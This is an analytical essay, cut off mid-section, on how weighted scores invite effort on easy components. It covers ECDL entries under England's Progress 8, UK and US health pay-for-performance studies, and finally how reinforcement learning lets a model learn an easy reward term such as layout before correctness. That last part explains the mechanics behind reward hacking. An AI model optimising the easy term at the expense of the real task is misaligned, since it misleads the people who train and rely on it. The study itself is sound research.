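Schools received 450 ECDL certificates in the first three months of 2014 and 9,650 in the same months of 2015. The number rose from 26,250 in the year to June 2015 to 117,200 in the year to June 2016, the increase of nearly 350 per cent in Staufenberg's headline. Tes' *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification dropped from league tables after ‘gaming’ fears* (2017) gives a rise of 123 per cent, from 55,150 to 122,950, because it counts the year to September, which puts the summer of 2015 in the earlier year. By 2017 there were about 150,000 entries, more than a quarter of the number of pupils taking GCSEs, according to FFT Education Datalab.

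BCS attributed the early growth to schools teaching the new computing curriculum and to pupils switching from its older qualifications. Ofqual's statisticians suggested that the growth in 2016 could be due to the ECDL being on the list for the 2018 performance tables. Both may have contributed, but a new curriculum doesn't explain why some schools entered nearly everyone.

FFT Education Datalab offers another explanation for how quickly the ECDL spread. Progress 8 is zero-sum because it compares every school with the national average for similar pupils. When some schools find points that take little effort, the average rises and the others fall slightly behind. When the group recalculated the 2016 scores with its rescaled ECDL points, schools with few or no ECDL entries tended to move up a little. A head who disliked the ECDL therefore lost ground when other schools used it, and could avoid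 this only by entering pupils too. A designer who audits a relative measure should expect any low-effort item to spread beyond the schools that would have chosen it on their own.

The department could have found most of this before it published the first Progress 8 scores, for 2016. The PiXL advice was already in the press, and the gap between 52 and 38 points came from 2015 results. When Staufenberg asked about the surge, a spokesperson replied that the department had reformed the system to count only high-quality courses, and that Progress 8 had to include core academic subjects. The core-subject requirement applied to seven of the ten slots.

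### Where the heaviest users got their points

Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'* (2018), a blog post from the schools inspectorate, has average scores for schools with very high ECDL entry. Multiplying each by its share of the weight shows where the total came from:

| Component | Average score | Share of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.09 | 0.2 | −0.018 |
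| Maths | +0.01 | 0.2 | +0.002 |
| Academic | −0.06 | 0.3 | −0.018 |
| Open | +0.88 | 0.3 | +0.264 |
| Total | | | +0.230 |

The sum matches the reported Progress 8 score of +0.23. The positive score comes entirely from the open slots, since the other seven slots together come to −0.034. A parent who saw only the total would have thought that these schools taught better than average in all subjects.

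The ECDL probably explains between a third and three quarters of the +0.88 advantage, if 2017 resembled 2016. In the rescaling exercise for 2016, some schools with high entry lost almost 0.2 from their Progress 8 score, while others with similar entry lost less than 0.1. A loss of 0.2 in the total equals about 0.67 in the open component, and a loss of 0.1 about 0.33. Other vocational courses may have supplied some of the rest of the advantage. Dickens reports in *Study suggests BTECs are scored too generously* that pupils taking BTECs, a large family of vocational qualifications, scored about a grade higher in them than in GCSE English and maths.

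A commenter under Ofsted's post suggests that vocational courses might look safer to a school because examiners mark them against fixed criteria. Better teaching can therefore raise the grades, whereas GCSE grades depend partly on how everyone else performed that year. If that is right, a point in an open slot was more certain and also took less effort to earn.

We can't tell from these figures what the schools were trying to do. Ofsted had seen gaps of 1.6 points between a school's open score and its English and maths scores. It found them alarming, but accepted that the open subjects might be well taught or the others badly taught. The near-average English and maths scores would fit a school that taught everything normally and added a short course in June. They would also fit a school that took lessons away from English, because there is no way to know from one year's scores what the English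 score would otherwise have been. If the course really took three days, it can't have taken much time from other subjects.

Averages also don't show which pupils gained and which lost. Peter Atherton, a college data manager whom Staufenberg quotes, thought the ECDL was displacing GCSEs that could have filled the open slots. A pupil who gave up drama for the ECDL may have lost two years of the subject, but one with an empty slot may have lost nothing. A mother commented under Phillips's report on grades that her son, who has ADHD, had retaken the exams several times and that she had never seen him so committed to anything academic.

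Ofsted also cites a count by the blog Data Educator, which found that 2,240 schools used the ECDL in 2017 and that 209 of them entered more than 95 per cent of their pupils. The scores of the heaviest users can't be applied to the other 2,000 or so schools, because some of those may have entered only pupils the qualification suited, and others may have picked out pupils with an empty slot. Entering only pupils with an empty slot gains more points per entry than entering everyone, but changes the school's average much less.

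### What schools did when it stopped counting

In February 2017 the department left the ECDL off its list for the 2019 tables. A month later it also removed the ECDL from the 2018 tables (Tes, *Schools won’t be judged on fast-track ECDL IT qualification from next year*, 2017), although schools had been teaching the course for those tables since September. The department said the ECDL "does not demonstrate the characteristics of a Technical Award", which does not address how long it took to teach. Dickens, in *Government drops ‘fast-track’ ECDL qualification from league tables*, quotes a different explanation from BCS, that pupils would by then have learnt these skills in earlier years.

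According to Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification*, the average Progress 8 score fell from 0.20 in 2017 to −0.04 in 2018 at schools that had entered 90 to 100 per cent of their pupils for the ECDL, and from 0.04 to −0.11 at those that had entered 80 to 89 per cent. The −0.04 is very close to the −0.034 that the heaviest users had earned outside the open slots in 2017. The match may be partly luck, because the two groups are not identical and the ECDL filled only one of the three open slots.

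FFT Education Datalab found a similar pattern in multi-academy trusts, which are groups of schools under common management. Trusts that had entered more than 80 per cent of their pupils for the ECDL fell by 0.13 on average, while those that had entered 40 per cent or less stayed level or rose slightly. The correlation between entry and change was −0.43. Three trusts fell much further, by 0.38, 0.42 and 0.48, and Datalab thinks the ECDL might account for about half of those falls. The table of grades supports this, because replacing a starred distinction with an average GCSE result lowers a pupil's score by only 0.27. A fall of 0.48 must therefore have some other cause as well, unless many pupils had nothing else to put in the slot.

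ECDL entries also fell. In its statistics for 2018, as reproduced by FE News, Ofqual said the sharp drop in ECDL certificates was most likely due to the qualification's removal from the tables. Ofqual also recorded more certificates from The Learning Machine (TLM), a smaller exam body whose IT course still counted in the open slots. Schools Week's *Schools turn to new IT course in droves after ECDL scrapped* reports that registrations for that course rose from 7,769 one year to more than 14,000 the next. The article calls these schools, but they are presumably pupils, since England has far fewer secondary schools than that.

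TLM denied that its course was easy, and its own figures are mixed. Nearly 14 per cent of candidates got the lowest grade, against 2.8 per cent in the equivalent GCSE, but 7.9 per cent got an A*, against 3.5 per cent. Schools had turned to the course as the next easiest source of points after the ECDL was removed, but it replaced only a small part of the ECDL's 150,000 entries, partly because TLM didn't have enough assessors and turned schools away. A school leader complained that the limit would give an unfair advantage to the schools that had got in.

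Schools had done much the same more than a decade earlier, when the intermediate GNVQ, a vocational course in information technology, was worth four GCSEs. Tes reported that the number of students taking one school's version of it had grown from 1,600 in 2000 to a projected 100,000, while entries for GCSE ICT fell by 24,000. Its replacement, DiDA, was also worth four GCSEs. *Schools drop new four-GCSE computing course* (Tes, 2006) reported that schools were beginning to cut back on DiDA because staff found that pupils needed more teaching time to get good grades than they had for the GNVQ. The evidence is only staff reports and unofficial first results, but because the reward stayed the same, it comes closer than the ECDL does to isolating the effect of teaching time.

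### The slots proposed for 2029

Progress 8 still has the slots described above, but the government has been trying to change them since November 2025. An independent curriculum review led by Becky Francis had recommended scrapping the separate EBacc measure and keeping the structure of Progress 8, with only a new name for the academic slots. The government agreed to scrap the EBacc measure but also announced a redesign of Progress 8, as Tes' *Progress 8 reform* (2025) explains. According to Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform*, the new version would first apply to the 2029 exams.

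The Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension*, a consultation paper from February 2026, says that performance measures should "incentivise the behaviours we want to see". Its model has two slots for science, two for breadth and two for the pupil's free choice. English and maths keep their double weight, according to the exam board OCR's summary, *DfE consults on progress 8 with new science ‘slots’* (2026). The breadth slots must contain GCSEs from two of three categories (humanities, creative subjects and languages). Rethinking Assessment's *Rethinking Progress 8* mentions a proposed cap of two technical awards, which would reduce their maximum share of the weight from three tenths to two tenths.

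The plan has since changed again. In September 2026 the government announced that vocational GCSEs, with nationally set content, assessment and grading, would replace technical awards (Kenney, 2026, *New 'vocational GCSEs' to replace technical awards*). Ministers had promised a decision on Progress 8 for the summer but had not made it by October, and school leaders were worried about pupils who would soon have to choose their subjects (Booth, 2026, *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices*). On 30 November the Department for Education opened another consultation, *Education for all* (2026), which covers Progress 8 and runs until 7 February 2027.

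The breadth rule may have loosened since February. *England drops mandatory languages, adds AI GCSEs*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that pupils choose from two of four categories, the fourth being vocational and technical subjects. If that is right, and the other slots stay as they were in February, a pupil could fill one breadth slot and both choice slots with vocational GCSEs, which would bring the vocational share back to three tenths. A school would also be able to fill both breadth slots without any history, geography or foreign language, which the February version didn't allow.

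Critics have noticed the incentive. Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, warned that schools could steer disadvantaged children away from academic subjects, according to LBC's *Labour launches curriculum shake-up including speaking lessons and classes on spotting misinformation*. *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says* (Kenney, 2026) reports concern that the humanities could take a "significant hit", and that the schools minister, Georgia Gould, promised to watch the effects.

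Whether schools respond as the critics fear depends on how much work a grade in a vocational GCSE takes compared with one in history or French. National grading should at least stop exam boards from competing to offer the easiest course, which the old list of approved qualifications allowed, but it won't by itself make a grade 7 in robotics as hard to get as a grade 7 in history. The department could check whether the grades are equally hard to get before 2029 by giving draft papers to pupils who are also taking established GCSEs and comparing their results. Education Datalab made a similar comparison for the ECDL, but only after schools had begun entering pupils for it.

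## Testing the prediction against health-care incentive schemes

English schools kept good records of the points they earned but poor records of the teaching they gave up to earn them. This trade-off is easier to study in health care, because hospitals and family doctors also record care that earns them nothing.

Even with those records, a rise in a paid component doesn't prove that staff moved effort to it. They may have started recording care they already gave, or the component may have been rising for years before anyone paid for it. A small rise is hard to interpret, because a component near its maximum can't rise much further even if staff work harder on it. And if the payments make staff work more overall, one component can rise without staff putting less effort into the others.

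### How the Quality and Outcomes Framework pays

Much of the evidence concerns the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the National Health Service introduced across the UK in April 2004. It pays general practices, most of them small organisations owned by their doctors, for their results on a list of indicators. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) report in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* that the original list had more than 150 indicators and that the payments made up 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income.

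A typical clinical indicator is a percentage, such as the share of patients with diabetes who have had a flu vaccination. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2012) gives the 2004 payments on this indicator for a practice of average size, with 6,411 patients and three full-time doctors. The practice earned nothing until coverage reached 25 per cent, then £3.75 for each further percentage point, up to a maximum of £225 at 85 per cent.

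Doctors could also leave out patients for whom they judged a treatment unsuitable, a step called exception reporting. They left out 13 per cent of patients from this indicator. A practice with 100 diabetic patients that left out 13 needed to vaccinate only 74 of the remaining 87 to get the full payment.

The distance between the thresholds affects the return as much as the number of points does. In the 2006 version, one diabetes indicator and one heart disease indicator each paid up to £2,118. Practices earned the diabetes money between 40 and 50 per cent, so each percentage point was worth £211.80. They earned the heart disease money between 40 and 70 per cent, which made each percentage point worth £70.60.

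Most practices soon had little left to earn. They achieved an average of 96 per cent of the available points, and many exceeded the upper thresholds. A practice in that position has no financial reason to favour one indicator over another, so its later results are weak evidence of where effort goes.

### Points for work and points for health

According to Fleetcroft and Cookson (2006), the QOF's payments were meant to reflect likely workload. If the workload estimates were right and the thresholds didn't distort them, the QOF was a balanced contract of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, and the equal-returns rule would predict that practices would not favour any indicator.

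Such payments don't steer doctors towards the care that helps patients most. Fleetcroft and Cookson took eight preventive treatments, covering 38 of the 81 clinical indicators, and compared the maximum payment for each with its likely benefit to the population. Public Finance's *GP quality cash might not improve care* quotes their finding that "workload does not appear to be well correlated with likely health gain".

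In 2012, Fleetcroft and colleagues repeated the comparison with 28 indicators, which accounted for 41 per cent of the incentive payments. For each indicator, they calculated how much a practice earned from one more percentage point on the indicator and how much patients gained, in lives saved or in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year in full health). They then tested whether patients gained more from the indicators that earned practices more.

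The payment for an indicator had no statistically significant link to its estimated health benefit. For lives saved, the rank correlation was 0.22 in the 2004 scheme and −0.03 in the 2006 scheme. In 2006 a percentage point on the smoking cessation indicator earned £87.22 and a point on flu vaccination for diabetics earned £8.31, although full vaccination was estimated to save about six times as many lives. Part of that gap in payment may reflect workload, because a percentage point covers more patients when the group is larger.

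The correlations for QALYs were higher, at 0.43 and 0.37, but they were based on nine and twelve indicators. With nine indicators, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link between money and health.

The QOF set its payments by workload rather than health gain, so it is a weak test of whether practices concentrate their effort on easy points.

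### What practices recorded when payments started and stopped

Ho and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of the QOF and combined data from 11 of them to see how far each indicator departed from its earlier trend after payments for it began and after they stopped. Payments for many indicators ended at the end of March 2014, and Scotland ended all QOF payments two years later.

The method is an interrupted time series. Suppose an indicator stood at 50, 54 and 58 per cent in the three years before payment. Its trend predicts 62 per cent after one year and 70 after three. If practices then record 68 and 71, the estimated effect shrinks from 6 points after one year to 1 after three, even though the indicator never fell. Ho and colleagues required at least three measurements before the change and three after. Where a study didn't report an effect, the reviewers calculated it from the raw figures, sometimes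 reading them off published graphs.

The researchers reported medians because they thought the indicators were too varied to share one true effect. The figures below are percentage points above or below the earlier trend.

| Type of indicator | Payment added, 1 year | Payment added, 3 years | Payment removed, 1 year | Payment removed, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
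| Complex process | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

A doctor can carry out a simple process, such as recording blood pressure, during any visit. A complex process, such as screening a diabetic patient's retina, usually needs separate arrangements. Intermediate outcomes include controlled blood pressure. Treatments include flu vaccination, which accounted for all the largest gains in that group.

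After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above their trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. The payments may have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway, since guidelines and training were already raising many of the indicators.

The table isn't enough to test the prediction that effort goes to the easiest component, because the review compares types of indicator without giving the payment and working time for each indicator. Recording blood pressure fits into any appointment, yet complex processes rose about four times as much in the first year. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, for at least two reasons. The scheme was supposed to pay more for indicators that took more work, so a complex process needn't have given a lower return per hour. Indicators with low scores before payment also had more room to rise, and across all indicators the correlation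 between the starting level and the first-year effect was −0.77.

### Recording, ceilings and trends in the QOF

The falls after payments stopped are easier to interpret than the rises after they began, because recorded quality had been level before the withdrawals and there was little earlier trend to account for. To estimate the effect of adding a payment, Ho and colleagues had to assume that earlier improvement would have continued at the same rate, which nobody can check. For 11 indicators, that trend would have passed 100 per cent by the third year, so they left those out of the three-year figures. They acknowledge that ceilings may lead them to underestimate the payments' effect.

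Practices also had a preparatory year, 2003–04, when they knew the indicators but weren't yet paid for them. Some indicators started to rise faster then, which makes it harder to say when the old trend ended.

The largest falls may reflect changes in recording more than changes in care. Practices didn't routinely record some complex processes, such as giving pregnancy advice to women with epilepsy, before the QOF paid for them. When the payments stopped, doctors may have kept giving the advice but stopped recording it. Intermediate outcomes have a related problem, because the scheme counts a missing blood pressure reading as a failure to control blood pressure. A practice that measures more patients can therefore raise its control figure without improving anyone's blood pressure.

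Ho and colleagues compared 14 groups of similar indicators that had data on both adding and removing payment, to avoid comparing different kinds of task. After one year, adding payment had raised the indicators by a median of 3.8 points, and removing it had lowered them by 3.9. After three years, the gain had shrunk to 1.4 points, while the loss was still 3.9.

*A pay for performance scheme in primary care*, which draws together interview studies of the QOF, reports that staff themselves attributed much of the improvement in scores to consistent recording and new routines. One staff member said of the payments that "even if we didn't necessarily buy into the clinical benefit, it was worth doing".

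Some practices appear to have gone further. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and were at the payment target. Ho and colleagues treat this as an example of gaming.

Some of the improvement went beyond record-keeping. One national study in the review looked at hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent. Admissions for QOF conditions fell by 2.7 per cent relative to those for other conditions in the first year, and by 7.7 per cent by the third. Other programmes had the same aim, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the QOF. Deaths from the conditions the QOF covered did not decline faster in the UK than in a matched group of other countries.

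None of this shows whether doctors neglected one paid indicator to work on another. The review compares each indicator with its own past, so it would detect a shift in effort only if the neglected indicator fell below its trend. The withdrawal of some payments in 2014 would be a good test. If practices divide their time as the equal-returns rule predicts, performance on the indicators that still carried payments should have risen when payments for the others ended.

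The closest thing to such a finding comes from a study of diabetes care, which found that control of blood pressure and cholesterol improved while control of blood sugar got worse, although the QOF paid for all three. One would expect this pattern if doctors put their time into whichever targets were easier to reach. But without data on the hours doctors spent on each target, the result is only suggestive, and other studies found that doctors were starting patients on glucose-lowering drugs earlier.

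The evidence about care outside the scheme is somewhat better. One study followed 19 indicators that the QOF never paid for. They were on trend after one year and a median of 1.9 points below it after three. The decline was mostly in simple processes, which fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed. Patients also reported seeing the same doctor less consistently. But some practices extended the care they were paid for to patients outside the paid groups, for example by giving them advice on stopping smoking.

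### Patients outside the Advancing Quality scheme

A study of English hospitals examined how incentive payments for the care of some patients affect other patients. The scheme it studied, Advancing Quality, began in north-west England in October 2008, and all 24 eligible hospital trusts joined. It covered three emergency conditions (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) and three planned operations, using 25 measures of the care process and three of outcomes.

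In the first year, hospitals in the top quarter of the region earned a 4 per cent bonus on their income from these patients, and those in the second quarter earned 2 per cent. The organisers later rewarded hospitals for reaching a fixed level, and from April 2010 they withheld money from those that fell short. About £3.2 million a year was at stake across the region. Hospitals also got training, software and specialist nurses.

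Earlier evaluations found that mortality among the targeted emergency patients fell by 0.88 percentage points in the first 18 months, though other methods gave smaller figures and a later study found no lasting effect. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to emergency patients with 50 conditions that the scheme didn't cover. It used records of about 3.7 million of these patients, treated by 6,601 physicians in 144 trusts between October 2007 and September 2011.

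They set out several ways in which the scheme could have affected these patients:

- Physicians might give more of their own time to targeted patients.
- Hospitals might give targeted patients priority for shared equipment and wards.
- Investments made for targeted patients, such as extra nurses, might help others too.
- Physicians might learn better habits from the scheme, or pick them up from colleagues.
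- Hospitals might send untargeted patients to different physicians or departments.

To tell these apart, Britteon and colleagues counted how many targeted patients each physician treated per quarter, and how many other physicians in the same specialties treated. If neither the physician nor the others treated any, a change among that physician's patients must come from the hospital as a whole, not from time the physician spent on the scheme. Among physicians who did treat targeted patients, deaths should rise with the number treated if lost time is the cause, and fall if learning is.

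The researchers compared the change in 30-day death rates in the north-west with the change elsewhere in England, adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. Death rates among untargeted patients fell in both places but fell less in the north-west, a relative increase of 0.221 percentage points. With a standard error of 0.125, this increase isn't statistically significant. It shrank to 0.070 points when they also adjusted for changes in which physicians and specialties treated these patients, so some of the apparent harm was associated with how hospitals reallocated patients.

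The average combined effects in opposite directions. Among patients whose physician had no contact with the scheme, directly or through colleagues, mortality rose by 0.321 points relative to the rest of England (standard error 0.114), an increase of about 5 per cent from its earlier level. For each targeted patient a physician treated per quarter, mortality among that physician's other patients was 0.008 points lower. Colleagues' exposure made no detectable difference.

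By these estimates, the benefit cancels the harm at about 40 targeted patients a quarter. The average physician in the north-west treated 33, so the two nearly balanced. But most untargeted patients had a physician with little or no exposure.

Britteon and colleagues conclude that hospitals diverted resources from untargeted patients and that physicians learned from the scheme. The first conclusion is plausible, but the main estimate of harm depends partly on how they measured exposure. When they used the share of a physician's patients who were targeted instead of the number, that estimate, the increase for patients of unexposed physicians, fell from 0.321 to 0.093 and was no longer significant. They interpret the difference as a sign of learning, which should depend on how many cases a physician has handled. In several other checks, the estimate stayed between about 0.28 and 0.36.

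The study had only one year of data from before the scheme, so a regional change at about the same time could also have contributed to the result. The score also gave no weight to the patients in this study. Their deaths may be evidence that hospitals neglected unscored work, but not of how a hospital divided its effort between scored conditions such as pneumonia and heart attacks.

### Eleven indicators in El Salvador

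A trial in El Salvador comes closer to answering that question, because it tracked all the components of a weighted score and some work outside it. Bernal and Martinez (2020) randomly assigned 38 of 75 community health teams to earn rewards over 12 months, as reported in *In-kind incentives and health worker performance*. A rural team had seven members, including a doctor, two nurses and three community health workers.

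The score had 11 indicators of care for mothers and children, worth 5 to 15 points each and 100 in all. The designers gave more points to targets they expected to take more effort, much as the QOF did. A team earned all of an indicator's points if it met the target and none otherwise. A team with 60 points could choose $650 worth of equipment for its workplace, such as a laptop or a microwave, and a team with 90 points could choose $1,000 worth.

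All 75 teams got the same feedback and public recognition, so any difference between the groups should come from the rewards. Bernal and Martinez analysed the 64 teams with complete data. They grouped the indicators into four areas and expressed the effects in standard deviations so that they could average measures with different spreads.

| Area | Indicators | Effect of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
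| Community outreach | 2 | 0.17 |
| Quality of care in pregnancy | 2 | 0.14 |
| Timeliness of care | 2 | 0.10 |
| Use of services | 5 | 0.10 |

All four areas improved, although the result for timeliness was only borderline statistically significant. The five indicators of service use covered contraception, births in a health facility, vitamin and mineral supplements, deworming pills, and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Each rose by three to five percentage points. Most of these increases weren't significant on their own, but the average increase across the five was.

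Contraception and supplements carried 15 points each, and deworming and vaccination only 5, yet all four went up by similar amounts. This is good evidence that a weighted score doesn't automatically draw effort to a single component. The result is still consistent with the equal-returns rule. If the designers judged the effort well, no indicator offered a much better return than the others, and the rule would predict that effort would be spread across them.

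The all-or-nothing targets did give teams a reason to focus on the indicators just within reach, but the average results don't show whether they did. Bernal and Martinez cite qualitative evidence suggesting that teams valued the rewards more as recognition than for the goods, which would weaken that reason.

The weakest teams may have been more selective. The 30 teams with fewer than 60 points before the trial made their clearest gains in outreach (0.26) and quality of care (0.13), while their gain in the use of services (0.07) was too small to distinguish from zero. Bernal and Martinez point out that outreach is mostly the job of community health workers and that quality depends mainly on doctors and nurses, so neither needs much coordination within the team. Getting more families to use services takes the whole team. The 15 strongest teams improved in timeliness (0.29) and the use of services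 (0.19).

There is only limited evidence that weak teams went for the easier points. The difference between 0.26 and 0.07 is about 1.6 times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent. The strongest teams also made their largest gain in outreach, at 0.34, so outreach may have been the easiest area for everyone.

The 19 teams in between, which began with 60 to 69 points, did not respond. They already had enough points for the smallest reward, and ten more would have added only 100 dollars.

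Bernal and Martinez checked whether teams had cut back on three activities outside the contract: detecting diabetes, high blood pressure and cervical cancer. They found no sign of it. The average effect was +0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03, which rules out a large decline. But each team was responsible for about 300 services, so it could have cut back on others.

In 33 areas, they could also compare medical records with separate household surveys on four outcomes, a check that most studies lack. Timely check-ups after birth rose by 12 points in the records and by about 6 in the surveys. Many records had left out visits by community health workers, so part of the recorded gain probably came from better record-keeping. Across the four outcomes, the two sources didn't differ significantly, but with so few areas the test could have missed a moderate difference.

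Teams without rewards also improved, and after six months the two groups' scores were still indistinguishable. The teams without rewards knew they would become eligible later and may have started early. If so, the trial understates the effect of the rewards.

### Whether hospitals improve most where the next point pays most

The most direct test comes from the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme in the United States. The programme withholds 2 per cent of hospitals' basic payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, and redistributes the money according to a composite score. It redistributed about 1.9 billion dollars in 2019, according to *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*.

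*Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the score for the 2015 financial year, which combined 26 measures in four groups. Twelve measures of clinical process shared 20 per cent of the weight, eight of patient experience shared 30 per cent, and five of outcomes, including deaths, shared 30 per cent. Medicare's spending per patient was the only measure in the fourth group and had the remaining 20 per cent. Gaining a full mark on spending was therefore worth 12 times as much as gaining one on a single process measure, although the two groups had equal weight.

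On most measures, a hospital received the higher of two scores. The first was based on its standing among other hospitals, with no points for being below the median and the full 10 for matching the average of the best tenth. The second gave up to 9 points for improving on its own past performance. The number of points gained from a small improvement therefore varied between hospitals, even though they all faced the same weights. A hospital already among the best on a measure had no more points to gain from it, while one in the upper middle could gain a good deal.

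This variation lets us compare hospitals on the same measure, so we don't need to know how much harder it is to prevent a death than to improve a survey score, as long as each measure is about equally hard to improve at every hospital. Norton and colleagues calculated how much each hospital's total score would rise if it moved up by a tenth of the ranking on a given measure. They then tested whether hospitals with more to gain on that measure improved more on it from one year to the next.

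Hospitals often responded as predicted. Norton (2024), in *Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, reports a statistically significant link in the expected direction for 7 of the 15 measures tested. Chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Hospitals responded even though they waited about two years for the money and the doctors and nurses who made the decisions didn't receive it.

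The test found no such link for the other eight measures, so the prediction holds only for some measures. Regression to the mean can also distort the comparison. A hospital at the top of the ranking has nothing to gain the next year, but it is also more likely than others to have had a lucky year and to slip back. That decline would look like a response to incentives even if the incentives had no effect.

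In *Moneyball in Medicare*, a later paper with the same main title, Norton, Lawton and Li used data from about 2,700 hospitals between 2015 and 2018. They found that hospitals with larger incentives improved more, but not in proportion. Even a small incentive produced noticeably more improvement than none, which Norton describes as a large jump at zero. Managers may respond more to whether a measure can still earn points than to how many it can earn. If so, the safest prediction would be that hospitals neglect components with nothing left to gain, and a precise ranking of the others would be less reliable.

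For about a third of hospitals, one more death among the relevant patients would not have changed future payments. For the rest, avoiding a death was worth a median of under 10,000 dollars, though for a few hospitals it was worth as much as 40,000.

The same formula implies an exchange rate between lives and money, because a hospital could earn the same points by reducing deaths or by reducing spending. Norton and his co-authors estimate the rate at about $1.2 million of savings per quality-adjusted life year. The usual range for judging medical treatments is $50,000 to $200,000, so in their view the score overvalues quality relative to savings. A hospital might still concentrate on reducing spending if that took little enough effort.

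### What kind of shift each study found

Most of this research examines whether incentives draw effort away from unweighted work. Results from Advancing Quality and the QOF's 19 unpaid indicators suggest some harm to that work, but the trial in El Salvador found none in the three activities it examined. Changes in recording explain the QOF's suspicious blood pressure readings and probably part of El Salvador's gain in check-ups after birth. They may also explain much of the apparent decline in practices' performance when QOF payments stopped.

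Researchers have paid far less attention to whether effort moves between weighted components. Only the two studies of Hospital Value-Based Purchasing test directly whether improvement follows the return on each component. They show where hospitals improved most, which doesn't establish that effort or performance fell on less rewarding measures. El Salvador adds indirect evidence from a score whose designers had tried to match points to the effort required.

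The wider literature is similarly lopsided. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, sorted the unintended effects described in 41 papers. They list 17 papers for "tunnel vision" (neglecting what a scheme doesn't measure or reward), 16 for gaming, and four for "suboptimization" (improving one component of a total while ignoring the effects on the others).

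## How a trained model finds the easiest reward term

Health-care researchers could only infer from results how hospitals and practices had divided their effort. In reinforcement learning, a known formula turns the scores of sampled outputs into changes to the model, so we can calculate how much each reward term contributes to an update. We don't need to assume that the model plans, knows the reward weights or can tell which term is easy.

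### What each term contributes to an update

Let the score of an output y be

R(y) = w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + … + wₙRₙ(y),

where each R is a reward term and each w its weight. Training changes the model's internal numbers to raise the average of R over the outputs the policy produces. Take one of those numbers, θ (theta), and let s(y) be how fast the logarithm of y's probability rises as θ increases. If s(y) is positive, a small increase in θ makes y more likely. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard result that the average score rises with θ at a rate equal to the average of R(y)s(y).

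The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so an increase in θ can't make every output more likely. The gains and losses balance, and s(y) averages exactly zero. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The average score therefore rises with θ at the rate

w₁Cov(R₁, s) + w₂Cov(R₂, s) + … + wₙCov(Rₙ, s).

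A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. The standard deviation of s is the same for every term, so a term's effect on θ depends on its correlation with s, its own standard deviation among the outputs, and its weight, which is the only one of the three that the designer chooses.

If every output gets the same value on a term, the term's standard deviation is zero. A check that every output fails, or that every output passes, therefore has no effect on the update at any weight.

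### Layout first, correctness later

In the earlier example, a model learning to write computer code gets one point for the required layout and one for passing the tests. If a share p of its outputs passes a check, the standard deviation of the reward term for that check is √(p(1 − p)). If half of the outputs have the right layout early in training and 1 per cent pass the tests, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. The layout term therefore affects training about five times as strongly as the test term, provided both are equally correlated with s.

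With small samples, the tests affect only some updates. If training draws eight outputs for each prompt, about 92 per cent of these groups contain no working program, and in those groups the tests have no effect on the update. More than 99 per cent of the groups contain both good and bad layouts.

A simple calculation shows how this develops. Suppose one internal number controls only the odds of a correct layout and another controls only the odds of a working program. The average score rises with each number at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for layout and 0.0099 for the tests. The gap is now 25-fold, because s also varies less when success is rare. If each update moves the two numbers in proportion to these rates, the pass rates change as follows:

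| Share of the run completed | Correct layout | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1% |
| 12% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 99% | 50% |

By the time layout reaches 99 per cent, its standard deviation has also fallen to 0.1, and the tests have become the stronger influence. In this calculation, learning the layout first doesn't delay the tests, because each number changes just as it would if trained alone. One update can improve both layout and correctness, whereas a nurse can't spend the same hour on both waiting times and infections. Real models use the same internal numbers for many behaviours, and training software often rescales the steps, so the table is a guide to the order of events but not their timing.

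Learning the easy term first does lasting harm if training stops early. A team that runs out of computing time an eighth of the way through this run has a model that writes neatly laid-out programs, almost none of which work. The average score has still risen from 0.51 to 0.91, which could look like success.

Harm can also last when the terms conflict. Suppose the required layout leaves room for only one line of reasoning, but hard problems need ten. As the model learns to follow the layout, it becomes less likely to solve those problems correctly. The layout term also continues to affect training after nearly every output satisfies it, because an output that breaks the layout to reason at length loses a point.

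The last danger is that the model stops producing varied outputs before it has learned the harder task. Shen and colleagues describe how sampled outputs become more alike as a policy settles on a few ways of answering. If early training leaves the model writing code that works once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a hundred, training on the tests takes more than nine times as long to reach a 50 per cent pass rate in the calculation above, and if the code never works, the tests have no effect.

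### How GRPO lets one term weaken another

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of training language models to reason. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A(y) = (R(y) − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

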